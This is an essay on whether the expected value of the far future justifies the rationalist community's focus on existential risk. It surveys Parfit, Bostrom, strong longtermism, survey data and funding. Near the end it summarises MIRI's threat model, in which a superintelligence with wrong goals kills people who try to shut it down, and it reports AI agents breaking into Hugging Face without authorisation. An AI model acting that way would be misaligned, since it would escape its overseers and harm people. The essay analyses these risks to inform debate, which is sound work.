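# Does the expected value of the long-term future justify the rationalist community's focus on existential risk?

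## The rationalist community, existential risk and expected value

The rationalist community is a loose movement of people who want to reason better, many of whom fear what advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may do to humanity. It formed in the 2000s around a handful of blogs and is centred in the San Francisco Bay Area. Its members have given an unusually large share of their attention, money and working lives to existential risks, above all AI. These are dangers that could end humanity or permanently wreck its prospects.

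A well-known justification for the rationalist community's focus on existential risk is based on expected value. An existential catastrophe would kill people now living and prevent all later generations from existing, so even slightly lowering its probability would do more good than almost anything else. Some rationalists accept this argument. Others think it is unnecessary because they expect the danger to arise within their own lifetimes. Critics inside and outside the community would prefer that the effort go elsewhere.

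### Who the rationalists are

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, is the community's oldest institution and predates its blogs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded it under a different name in 2000. Its early research looked for ways to design a "friendly" AI, one whose goals would stay compatible with human interests. By 2023 or 2024 its leaders had concluded that human extinction is the default outcome of further AI development, and they turned to governance and persuading the public.

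Yudkowsky also wrote the Sequences, a long series of essays on probability, evidence and cognitive bias. They became the founding texts of LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky launched in February 2009. So from the start, people who came to read about clear thinking were reading the founder of an institute for AI risk. The Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, began in 2012 as a spin-off of MIRI. In 2013 a psychiatrist writing as Scott Alexander started Slate Star Codex, a blog on science, medicine, philosophy and politics that drew a much larger readership. Its successor, Astral Codex Ten, opened in January 2021.

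The community has no formal membership and unclear boundaries. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) covered 5,975 readers. Among those who answered the question, about 13% identified as rationalists or "Less Wrongers", 44% said "sorta" and 44% said no. Even in LessWrong's survey for 2024, 12% of respondents did not consider themselves members of the LessWrong community.

Two related movements are easy to confuse with the rationalists, and hostile press coverage often treats all three as one. One is effective altruism, which tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Its members fund malaria prevention and farmed animal welfare as well as AI safety. Rationalism is about forming true beliefs and reaching one's goals, whatever they are, and requires no commitment to charity. Still, the two movements overlap heavily. In the 2024 LessWrong survey, 26% of respondents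 counted themselves as effective altruists, 31% said "sorta" and 43% said no.

Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. People in either movement may hold or reject it. Strong longtermism is the further claim that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our most important decisions. The word "longtermism" dates from the late 2010s, well after MIRI and LessWrong had settled on AI as their main worry, but the reasoning behind it is older.

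### Existential risk and expected value

The standard definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. In 2002, he defined it as a risk that would either end Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Extinction risk is narrower and covers only the first outcome, in which humanity dies out.

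An existential catastrophe does not have to involve human extinction. A worldwide tyranny that no one could ever overthrow would leave billions of people alive, but it would still count as an existential catastrophe because the loss would be permanent. So would a world in which AI systems took control from humans and kept it, if what followed was a poor substitute for what humanity could have achieved. A plague that killed half the world's population would be among the worst events in history, but it might be neither an extinction nor an existential catastrophe if the survivors recovered.

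Expected value is a way of comparing options whose results are uncertain. One lists the possible outcomes of each option, multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, and adds up the products. Suppose that a coastguard has one lifeboat and two ships are sinking. If the boat goes to the nearer ship, it will certainly save the 10 people aboard. The farther ship carries 100 people, but there is only a one-in-five chance that the boat will arrive in time. Counting each life saved as one unit:

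- Nearer ship: 1 × 10 = 10 lives.
- Farther ship: (0.2 × 100) + (0.8 × 0) = 20 lives.

A coastguard who maximises expected value sends the boat to the farther ship, knowing that four times out of five it will save nobody. This attitude is called risk neutrality. A risk-neutral person values a one-in-five chance of saving 100 people and a one-in-a-million chance of saving 20 million equally, at 20 expected lives each. This becomes important when the numbers grow.

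The same calculation applies to human extinction. With about eight billion people alive, a project that lowered the probability of extinction this century by one in a million would save 8,000 lives in expectation, which is already a good return if the project is cheap. But extinction would also prevent future people from ever living. If they count in the same way, the 8,000 is multiplied by the ratio of future people to present ones. Bostrom calculated the lives at stake in 2003 and argued that this ratio could be enormous. Most people who reject the argument accept the multiplication but dispute whether future lives should be included, whether the one in a million is more than a guess, and whether expected value is the right guide when probabilities are so small.

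### What the focus consists of

The best evidence on what rationalists believe is weak. It comes from a survey that volunteers run for LessWrong's readers most years, which had 3,083 respondents in 2016, 558 in 2023 and 279 in 2024. Respondents are also unusually committed. In 2024, 41% of them had read all or nearly all of the Sequences, which run to thousands of pages. The 2024 results are the latest available. Volunteers opened another survey in December 2025, but LessWrong's *Surveys*, an index of such polls and their results, had no findings from it as of June 2026.

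With those limits in mind, the answers show that respondents take catastrophe seriously but disagree widely about the odds. The median respondent in 2024 gave a 30% probability to a catastrophe that wipes out more than 90% of humanity before 2100, and the middle half of the answers ran from 10% to about 65%. The question does not match Bostrom's definition of existential risk, because if one person in ten survived, those some 800 million people might well rebuild. In 2023, respondents rated from 1 to 10 whether LessWrong's turn towards AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, had been good for the world. About 60% chose 7 or higher.

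The 2023 survey's questions on identity are even more useful because they are directly relevant to the expected-value argument. Respondents rated how well several labels fitted them on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Label | Mean rating | Rated 5 to 7 | Rated 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationalist | 5.4 | 78% | 12% |
| Effective altruist | 4.0 | 44% | 37% |
| Longtermist | 4.0 | 43% | 35% |
| Risk-neutral | 3.1 | 14% | 63% |

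If the community's priorities rested on the expected value of the far future, we would expect more longtermists than the survey found, and far more people who call themselves risk-neutral. The figures are evidence against this explanation, but they are not conclusive. Some respondents may have thought "risk-neutral" referred to their savings rather than their ethics, and a person can find the argument persuasive without adopting the label. The totals also don't show whether the respondents most worried about AI are the ones who lean towards longtermism.

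Respondents' timelines give a further reason for doubt. In 2024 their median age was 31, and their median date for the "singularity", when AI surpasses human intelligence and change becomes too fast to follow, was 2040. In 2023 the median respondent expected AI to handle the intellectual work of human experts by 2030. People who hold such views and also think the transition could go fatally wrong fear for their own lives, so they have a reason to care about AI risk whatever they believe about distant generations.

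Surveys of effective altruists are larger and cover the link between longtermism and AI more directly. Pedersen and Moss's *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* received about 1,850 responses. In it, 35% of respondents rated AI risks a top priority, and 30% rated global health and poverty a top priority. Respondents were divided on whether our impact on the very long-term future is the most important consideration in doing good, with clusters of agreement and disagreement and an average near neutral. Agreement was moderately associated with giving AI risks a higher priority. Respondents who rated AI risks highly also wanted more of the movement's resources to go to longtermist causes.

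That seems to support the view that the focus rests on the far future, at least among effective altruists. But the survey's wording makes the result less clear, because the category for resources was "Longtermist (including global catastrophic risks)". Someone who wanted to prevent an AI disaster in the next ten years, purely for the sake of people alive now, could reasonably have put the money there. One reader of the results raised a similar objection, asking why anyone would class AI risk as a longtermist cause. The association between AI and the explicit claim about the long-term future is harder to attribute to the survey's wording.

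People also disagree about how enthusiastic committed effective altruists are about longtermism. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (2024) presents them as lukewarm. A critic replied that this holds only for people on the movement's fringes, since highly engaged members favour longtermist causes. The survey's organisers answered that nearly all of their respondents were highly engaged. Pedersen and Moss's figures support the critic on the narrower point that support for longtermist causes is higher among highly engaged members, who would give these causes 39% of the movement's resources, compared with 30% among the less engaged. All these findings concern effective altruists, only some of whom are rationalists.

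Funding is easier to measure than belief, but harder to attribute to the rationalist community. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest compiled by a charitable funding platform, lists Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, as by far the largest donor. It gave about $409 million in 2025 and planned to allocate $1 billion to catastrophic risks in 2026. Coefficient Giving has its roots in effective altruism, and most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. AI safety is one of about a dozen causes it supports.

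The Survival and Flourishing Fund is closer to the rationalists. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has funded its grants since 2019, and Moskovitz joined as a second funder in 2026. The fund gave about $35 million in 2025 and expected to give $64 million in 2026. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) assigns 86% of the 2025 money to AI and 7% to biological risks. It classifies 89 recipient organisations based on a brief look at their websites, so the exact shares are rough, but no plausible reclassification would change the overall split much.

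The clearest case of rationalists directing money themselves is Lightcone Commons, a scheme in which donors pool funds and invited evaluators advise on grants. Oliver Habryka, who leads the organisation that runs LessWrong, announced it in July 2026. Yudkowsky, Alexander and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, are among the fifteen evaluators. The organisers expected to grant about $45 million in the first round, but had not published a list of recipients by 1 November.

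Manifund warns that many of its figures are best guesses and that some money is counted twice, when a large donor gives it and again when the recipient passes it on. None of the figures covers rationalists' giving alone. The median respondent to the 2024 LessWrong survey had given $300 to charity in the past year, but the published totals are not broken down by cause.

The evidence is thinnest on careers. About 15% of the 2024 respondents worked in AI or studied it, a category that includes both people trying to make AI safer and people trying to make it more capable. About 24% considered themselves part of the AI alignment community, and another 29% said "sorta". Roughly one in eight had found a job or an employee through LessWrong. There seems to be no reliable count of how many rationalists have changed careers because of existential risk, let alone for the sake of the far future.

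### Two questions in one

The claim that the expected value of the long-term future justifies the rationalist community's focus on existential risk raises two questions. The first is whether the argument for it is sound, which requires that its premises about future people, probabilities and the effects of present action are true and that its conclusion follows from them. The second is whether the community's focus depends on this argument, so that rationalists who gave it up would have reason to give up their priorities too.

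Even if the argument from the expected value of the long-term future fails, the rationalist community's focus on existential risk may be justified if AI has a substantial chance of killing everyone within a few decades. The argument could also succeed without supporting what rationalists actually do, for instance because their work does not lower the risk or because some other project would improve the long-term future more.

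One position is that survival outweighs nearly everything else because humanity's entire future depends on it, so even a small reduction in existential risk has enormous expected value. A second is that the danger to people alive today is reason enough to make existential risk a priority, even without considering the far future. A third is that the money and talent devoted to existential risk would do more good elsewhere, such as in fighting poverty and disease or reducing animal suffering.

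## The case that survival outweighs everything else in expectation

### Parfit's two wars

In 1984 the British philosopher Derek Parfit asked his readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Hardly anyone disputes that each outcome is worse than the one before. Parfit asked whether the difference is greater between the first two or the last two. He expected most people to choose the first two, but he thought the difference between the two wars was many times greater.

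Parfit counted the generations that extinction would prevent as part of the loss. If only the people alive at the start of the war count, his answer is hard to defend. With today's population of about eight billion, a war that killed 99% would kill 7.92 billion people, and killing everyone would add another 80 million deaths, or about 1%. But those 80 million people, more than the present population of France, could rebuild if they survived, even if it took centuries, and their descendants might live on for as long as the Earth stays habitable.

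Parfit's comparison assumes that the survivors would recover. If they dwindled and died out within a few generations, both wars would end in extinction, and one would be only slightly worse than the other. He also left aside how likely either war was and what anyone could do to prevent it, which an argument about where to put money and effort must address.

### Bostrom's calculation

In 2003 Bostrom put numbers on the future that Parfit had in mind. He started from a question about delay. Stars are already burning, and nobody is using their energy. If humanity will one day settle space, every century of waiting is a century of lives that could have existed and never will. Bostrom estimated how many:

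- The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains about 10¹³ (ten trillion) stars.
- An advanced civilisation could use each star to power a planet-sized computer that performs 10⁴² operations per second.
- A human brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations per second or fewer, so each star could support 10²⁵ simulated minds.
- All the stars together could support 10³⁸ minds at once. If a life lasts about a century, a century's delay costs 10³⁸ lives, or roughly 10²⁹ per second.

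Many readers will doubt that a simulated mind is a person, so Bostrom also gave a more cautious estimate, which assumes that an average star supports ten billion biological humans. The supercluster could then hold 10²³ people, and each second of delay would still mean more than ten trillion fewer lives. He thought the exact numbers didn't matter as long as they were huge.

Bostrom argued that reducing existential risk matters far more than developing technology quickly, because galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that people can cause or prevent last for years or decades. Suppose the usable future is a billion years long. A ten-year delay loses one hundred-millionth of it, and an existential catastrophe loses everything that remains. Raising the probability of survival by one percentage point is then worth 1% of a billion years, or 10 million years. Since galaxies last longer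 than a billion years, Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of over 10 million years.

This comparison no longer depends on the number of stars. Whether the supercluster would hold 10²³ people or 10³⁸, the same number appears on both sides, so a reader who finds the simulated minds absurd can still rank safety above speed. The ranking does assume that the future will be very long, that its value will be fairly steady over time, and that starting later does not mean ending later. In *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord draws the value of humanity at each moment as a curve, so that the area under it is the value of the whole future. A short delay removes a thin strip of that area, while extinction removes everything after the date it happens.

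By this reasoning, a fifty-year halt to a dangerous technology is worthwhile if it lowers existential risk by more than one part in 20 million. Bostrom told utilitarians, who want to maximise total welfare, that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". He thought many non-utilitarians should agree, provided they add up value across people and do not discount it for coming later. His conclusion was more mixed for those who care only about people who would exist regardless of what we do.

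### The maxipok rule

In 2002 Bostrom introduced a rule of thumb called maxipok, which he restated in 2013. It says that people acting for the impartial good, rather than their own or their family's, should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

Maxipok is simple because it ignores all differences among OK outcomes. That is harmless only if those differences are small compared with the gap between an OK outcome and a catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), which argues against maxipok on longtermist grounds, calls the required assumption "Dichotomy": possible futures cluster at either very high value or almost none, and nothing we do can move them out of the two clusters. Bostrom himself had acknowledged that the concept of existential risk is less useful if many plausible futures vary continuously in how good they are.

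The essay splits the effect of an action into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and V the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it. The subscript 0 marks their values if one does nothing useful, and the subscript 1 their values after the action. Then:

Change in expected value = (P₁ − P₀) × V₀ + P₁ × (V₁ − V₀)

The term before the plus sign is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the term after it is the gain from making a surviving civilisation better. Someone following maxipok considers only the first gain.

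Suppose, as the essay does, that new bioweapons give small terrorist groups the power to kill everyone, creating a 1% risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would eliminate the risk, but its authoritarian control would make civilisation 5% less valuable for the rest of time. If we set the value of the future without this government at 100, the gain from safety is (1 − 0.99) × 100 = 1 and the change from lower quality is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5. The world government therefore lowers the expected value of the future by 4 points, but under maxipok we should still choose it.

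The numbers are invented, so the example shows only that maxipok can go wrong. How often it goes wrong depends on whether Dichotomy is roughly true. One defence of Dichotomy is that any decent civilisation would eventually work out what is best and do it. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that a permanent dictator might learn what is good and not care. Another defence is that value has an upper limit, which most surviving civilisations would come close to reaching. But this undermines any argument that relies on Bostrom's numbers. If a pleasant world of a hundred billion people is already close to the limit, 10³⁸ lives are hardly better, and much of the reason for treating survival as astronomically important disappears.

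Reducing existential risk still matters, as the essay agrees. But people who accept the whole argument about the size of the future might do better by influencing which values and institutions become permanent, an option that is easy to overlook when following Maxipok.

### Strong longtermism

Philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill developed a stricter form of the argument in *The case for strong longtermism* (2021). Their claim concerns a few kinds of decision, chiefly how a society or donor should spend money that could go to any cause, and which career a person should choose. The essay opens the debate in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), an Oxford University Press volume with contributions from supporters and critics.

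Axiology is the part of ethics concerned with which outcomes are better, leaving aside what anyone is obliged to do. Axiological strong longtermism is the claim that, in the most important decisions facing people today:

- every option that is near-best overall is near-best for the far future; and
- every option that is near-best overall does much more good in the far future than in the near future.

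The far future begins surprisingly late, for instance a hundred years from now. "Best" means best given what people know when they decide. Greaves and MacAskill think the good available in the far future is many times larger than the good available in the near future, which they do not consider small.

The proof uses a condition called the benefit ratio, which holds when the largest expected far-future benefit available without net near-term harm is many times the largest expected near-future benefit. Suppose the best option for the near future saves 10 lives there, and the best option for the far future without net near-term harm saves 100 there. The best option overall must then be worth at least 100 lives. Call an option near-best if it achieves at least 90% of the maximum, so that it is worth at least 90 lives. At most 10 of those can come from the near future, so at least 80 must come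 from the far future. Any near-best option therefore does at least eight times as much good in the far future as in the near future. If we also exclude options that do net near-term harm, any near-best option achieves at least 80% of the far-future good available.

This part of the argument is arithmetic, and anyone who adds near and far benefits together has to accept it. The dispute is over whether the benefit ratio holds. Greaves and MacAskill need to show that the future is large in expectation and that people today can predictably affect it.

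The effects of most actions are harder to predict further into the future. Someone who gives to a food bank can be fairly confident that the gift will provide meals next week, but has no idea whether it will make the year 3000 better. If the expected effects of every action faded in this way, the best option would usually be the one with the best near-term effects, however many people came later.

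Greaves and MacAskill answer with the idea of a persistent state, a condition of the world that tends to last for a very long time once it comes about. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021), a shorter version for general readers, compares the world to a golf ball that the wind is blowing around a putting green. While the ball is on the grass, a nudge makes little lasting difference. If it is about to drop into one of two holes, a nudge can determine which one it stays in. The nudge is valuable only if one hole is better than the other and the ball has not already fallen in.

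Extinction is the clearest persistent state, since humanity is extremely unlikely to evolve again. A world permanently controlled by an AI system, or by a dictator with AI police and soldiers, may be another. Survival is a less certain example. Greaves and MacAskill count it as persistent because they expect humanity to last a very long time on average, but a species that avoids one catastrophe can still die in the next. Their argument depends on survival being permanent, or at least very hard to end.

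### How many people the future may hold

Greaves and MacAskill take their population figures from Toby Newberry, who estimated how many lives each of six possible futures would contain. A "digital" life is the life of a conscious being running on a computer.

| Scenario | Duration in centuries | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, as long as a typical mammal species | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
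| Earth, with digital life | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Solar System, with digital life | 10⁷ | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, with digital life | 10¹¹ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

The last column is the product of the two before it. Even the smallest figure, 10¹⁴ or 100 trillion, is more than 10,000 times the number of people alive today. It corresponds to a fairly modest future in which humanity never leaves Earth and lasts a million years, with ten billion lives per century. Greaves and colleagues get the same figure by giving humanity a 0.1% chance of surviving for a billion years at the same rate.

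The largest scenario almost always dominates the expected number of future lives because the totals differ by so many powers of ten. Someone might be 99.99% sure that humanity will stay on Earth and die out at the expected time, and give the remaining 0.01% to the biological Milky Way scenario. The Earth scenario then contributes about 10¹⁴ lives to the expected number, while the Milky Way scenario contributes 0.0001 × 10³⁶ = 10³², a billion billion times as many. The expected number is therefore about 10³², even though this person is almost certain that the actual number will be about 10¹⁴.

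Pessimism has little effect on the calculation for the same reason. A 50% chance that humanity dies out tomorrow only halves the total. Lowering the probability of the Milky Way scenario from one in ten thousand to one in a trillion still leaves 10²⁴ expected lives.

Greaves and MacAskill adopt 10²⁴ as their main estimate and believe that any reasonable figure is at least that high. They argue that treating space settlement or digital minds as practically impossible would be overconfident, since no known scientific obstacle rules them out. They ask whether you would be as surprised to look into the future and see a civilisation spread across many solar systems as you would be to win the lottery.

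The figure of 10³⁶ assumes a civilisation that fills the galaxy to capacity and lasts for ten trillion years. Someone could think it quite likely that humans will reach a few other stars and still give that much larger achievement a minute probability. We can only guess at that probability, and the expected total is proportional to the guess.

Greaves and MacAskill recognise that some readers will not want tiny chances of fantastic futures to decide the question, so they repeat their calculations with two lower estimates. The first, 10¹⁸, assumes a one-in-a-billion chance of the biological Solar System scenario and no chance of digital life or settlement beyond the Solar System. The second, 10¹⁴, excludes space settlement and digital life.

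### Asteroids against bednets

Asteroid detection is a good test of the argument because its inputs are less speculative than those for most other dangers. Greaves and MacAskill compare it with insecticide-treated bednets, which protect people from malaria. They use a 2020 estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that nets save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They treat this as roughly the best anyone can do for people in the near future.

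The remaining risk comes from asteroids at least 10 kilometres across that astronomers have not yet found. The calculation runs as follows:

- The probability that one hits Earth in the next hundred years is about 1 in 150 million.
- If one hits, humanity has a 1% chance of dying out.
- Knowing about it in advance would let people try to deflect it or stockpile food, lowering that chance by a twentieth.

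Multiplying 1 in 150 million by 1% and by 5% gives 1 in 300 billion, the figure Thornley's *Summary* of the argument also reports. With 10²⁴ expected future lives, lowering the risk of extinction by that much saves about 3.3 trillion lives in expectation. Finding nearly all the remaining asteroids would cost at most $1.2 billion. At that maximum, each $100 saves roughly 300,000 lives in expectation.

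| Expected future lives | Lives saved per $100 of asteroid detection | Compared with bednets |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | about 300,000 | about 11 million times as many |
| 10¹⁸ | about 0.3 | about 11 times as many |
| 10¹⁴ | about 0.00003 | about 900 times fewer |

If the future holds 100 trillion lives, asteroid detection is far less cost-effective than bednets. The two are equally cost-effective at about 9 × 10¹⁶ future lives, and a one-in-ten-billion chance of the Solar System settlement scenario is enough to raise the expected number that high. People who agree about asteroids, costs and the value of future lives can therefore reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about a probability that nobody knows how to measure.

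The benefit to people now alive is almost irrelevant here. A 1-in-300-billion chance of saving eight billion people equals about 0.03 expected lives saved for $1.2 billion, or some $45 billion per life. Asteroid detection at this price is worthwhile only if the far future counts, so it tests the argument much more directly than work on a danger that might well kill people within decades.

The result also depends on how much asteroid work has already been done. NASA's Spaceguard Survey, which began in 1996, had cost $71 million by 2012 and had tracked over 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that every $100 spent on the survey lowered the risk of extinction by at least 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. Even if only 10¹⁴ lives are still to come, that is worth 0.05 lives, twice as many as the same $100 would have saved if spent on bednets. But the survey has already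 bought most of the available safety, so spending another $1.2 billion would buy far less.

Estimates of the risk can differ just as widely. Greaves and colleagues cite a 2007 calculation by Jason Matheny that a $20 billion deflection system would cut the chance of an extinction-level impact this century from one in a million to one in two million. With 10¹⁴ future lives, that saves 50 million lives at $400 each, a tenth of the cost per life saved with bednets. With the same future population, the $1.2 billion detection project costs about $3.6 million per life. The two estimates concern different projects, but a 9,000-fold difference for one of the better-understood existential risks is a reason for caution about relying on any such figure.

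Pandemic prevention is also slightly less cost-effective than bednets if there are only 10¹⁴ future lives. Among the projects that Greaves and MacAskill consider for further spending, only AI safety then beats bednets on all three population estimates, and they admit that they have no hard quantitative evidence for it. They reply that society could also fund research into which projects would most improve the far future, or invest money until a better opportunity arises. The benefit ratio would fail only if all of these options were nearly useless as well.

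That is a reasonable defence of strong longtermism, but it gives less support to the rationalist community's focus on existential risk. If the best way to help the far future were to keep money in a fund for the next century, strong longtermism would be true and most of the community's current spending on AI would be a mistake.

### From what is best to what one ought to do

Someone could accept all of this and deny that anyone has a duty to act on it. Most people think that morality leaves them some freedom to pursue their own projects, and that it forbids some acts even when the results would be good. Greaves and MacAskill respond with what they call the stakes-sensitivity argument:

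- When the stakes are very high, the personal cost is comparatively small and no serious moral prohibition stands in the way, one ought to choose an option that is near-best.
- The most important decisions facing people today meet these conditions.
- So in those decisions, one ought to choose an option that is near-best.

If the near-best options are those that do most for the far future, people ought to choose them. Greaves and colleagues illustrate the idea with a child who has lost a football in a shallow pond. Wading in to fetch it might do slightly more good than harm, but you don't have to. If the child is drowning, you must wade in. The sacrifice is the same in both cases, but the higher stakes create a duty.

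The principle fits a donor who has already decided to give away $10,000 and is choosing between charities, because changing the recipient costs the donor nothing. It fits less easily when a donor is deciding how much to give, because with 10²⁴ future people at stake, it could seem to require giving away almost everything. Greaves and MacAskill accept that there may be a limit to the sacrifice morality can require, but say that rich societies are nowhere near it. They also deny that the argument excuses atrocities, since some prohibitions may hold however much good is at stake.

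A more serious objection comes from philosophers who reject adding up small benefits across many people and think we should instead compare individuals' claims one at a time. A child who will die of malaria without a bed net has a very strong claim. Asteroid detection gives each future person only a minute increase in the chance of a good life, and on this view no number of minute claims can outweigh the child's.

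Greaves and MacAskill reply that this argument would prove too much. A Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War could expect to make very little difference to any particular person, and the same is true of someone deciding whether to vote or reduce their carbon emissions. Yet people have a duty to act in at least some of these cases. I would not rely heavily on these examples because, as Greaves and MacAskill note, nobody who votes has to leave an identifiable person to die to do so. A donor who funds work on asteroids instead of bednets comes closer to doing that, although the children whom the nets would have saved are also unknown in advance.

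### What the argument has to assume

Greaves and MacAskill's case for strong longtermism assumes a world that spends very little on the far future. They say they are unsure whether strong longtermism would still be true if a tenth of global output already went to the best long-term projects. In their 2021 essay, they described AI safety as extremely neglected and noted that Open Philanthropy, the only major foundation focused on it, spent under $30 million a year. By 2025, the much smaller Survival and Flourishing Fund alone was giving about that much to AI. Spending remains far below a tenth of global output, but the easiest opportunities may already be gone. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney similarly distinguish the minimal longtermism that the standard arguments establish from a more expansive form, and they reach no firm conclusion about which is more plausible.

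In a comment on the forum discussion *Is the Far Future Irrelevant for Moral Decision-Making?* (2024), Ord wrote that he does not endorse strong longtermism and that a weaker form is much more widely held. To justify a focus on existential risk, one needs only to show that the far future makes it a better use of resources than the alternatives, without making a general claim about today's most important decisions.

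At 10²⁴ future lives, asteroid detection beats bednets by a factor of about 11 million, so ordinary corrections make no difference. One could double the cost, halve the benefit and cut the probability of success by 99% without changing the conclusion. An objection has to remove many powers of ten, or reject the method of multiplying and adding altogether. The argument is exposed to objections of that size at each of the following premises:

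1. A benefit does not count for less only because it comes later. Greaves and MacAskill concede that even a modest rate of pure time preference, which shrinks the value of a benefit with each year that passes, would defeat their argument.
2. Future lives would be good on the whole, and a world without those lives is worse for lacking them.
3. If humanity avoids catastrophe in the near future, it has a good enough chance of surviving for an extremely long time. Otherwise, preventing one catastrophe only makes room for the next.
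4. Expected value is still the right guide when the chance of making any difference is one in millions or billions.
5. People can judge whether an attempt to improve the far future is more likely to help than to harm it.
6. Money and work can lower existential risk by enough to justify their cost.
7. No other use of the same money and work would do as much good, whether for people and animals alive now or for the far future.

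## The case that danger to people now alive is reason enough

Many rationalists think the case for reducing existential risk doesn't depend on claims about future generations. If AI may kill everyone within a few decades, concern for oneself, one's family and the other eight billion people alive seems enough to make preventing it a priority.

### "You and everyone you know"

Scott Alexander made this case to effective altruists in April 2022, in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*. The movement was then adopting "longtermism" as its public label, which Alexander thought was a bad way to introduce people to the danger from AI. He cited a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, that gave AI a 10% chance of transforming the world by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. On that timeline, he wrote, AI with the wrong goals might kill "you and everyone you know". A listener who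 first has to accept that people in the year 30,000 matter as much as people today may never consider whether the danger is real.

Alexander also claimed that longtermists and thoughtful people who look only a century ahead would rarely choose differently. He had to invent a case in which they would. Suppose one can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain, or have a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all ten billion people then alive. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives, and someone who counts only living people is indifferent. A longtermist chooses the chance of preventing the war. Alexander doubted that such choices come up in practice, because nobody can lift a billion people out of poverty for certain.

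Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, takes a more guarded position in *Debating myself*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He thinks the risks from advanced AI are so large and neglected that they would deserve attention even on modest estimates of how many people they affect. He is less convinced that they would if the risks were very small. For anyone who leaves out future generations, the case for focusing on them therefore depends heavily on how likely the catastrophe is.

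### MIRI's argument from likely extinction

MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), the institute's introduction to AI as an extinction threat, makes no appeal to future populations. It argues that AI companies are building something that will probably kill everyone:

- **AI will not stop at the human level.** Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and developers can enlarge an AI system by adding hardware. Superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans at everything, could follow quickly.
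- **A superintelligence will pursue goals persistently.** Companies want AI that can complete long, difficult projects, and a system that can do this must keep finding ways around obstacles.
- **It will have the wrong goals.** Developers reward good behaviour during training, but they cannot directly set what the system ends up pursuing. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, and the result was a species that also invents junk food.
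- **A superintelligence with the wrong goals will kill everyone.** This would not require malice. People could try to switch it off or build a rival, and they live on resources that it could use for something else.

MIRI's research leaders put the probability of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. They want a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence. As a first step, they want governments to build an "off switch", meaning the monitoring and legal powers needed to shut down the most advanced projects.

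With a probability that high, nobody has to multiply a tiny chance by an astronomical number, which Yudkowsky himself distrusts as a way of reasoning. But the conclusion requires all four steps. If each step has an 80% chance of holding given the earlier ones, the conclusion has about a 41% chance, and at 50% per step it has about a 6% chance. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) makes a related criticism of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yet even a 6% chance of extinction amounts to about 500 million expected deaths, so one can reject MIRI's confidence and still find the danger alarming.

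### How far informed estimates spread

Nobody can calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe from past frequencies, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. That year's International AI Safety Report judged that existing systems could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Scribner's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). The same article describes recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously, including a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. These incidents are evidence that AI systems can do serious things nobody authorised, but killing billions of people is far harder. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual, though a million deaths or $100 billion in losses counted as a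 catastrophe. Estimates of the probability of extinction or something close to it range from a few per cent to near certainty (Scribner, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, 2026; AI Impacts, *FAQ* on its survey of AI researchers). The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton calls all such numbers, including his own, wild guesses, and Shendruk objects in *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026) that they sound scientific but have no data behind them.

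| Who | Outcome and conditions | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | AI catastrophe | Not stated | 99.99% |
| MIRI's research leaders | Extinction, without an aggressive policy response | Not stated | Over 90% |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Extinction, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 3 years | 70% (reported) |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI | Extinction | Not stated | About 50% |
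| Geoffrey Hinton | AI catastrophe | Not stated | 10–20% |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment | Extinction | 10 years | Over 10% |
| Median AI researcher, 2023 survey | Extinction or a similar outcome | Varies by question | 5% on most wordings |

### What a one-in-a-million reduction is worth

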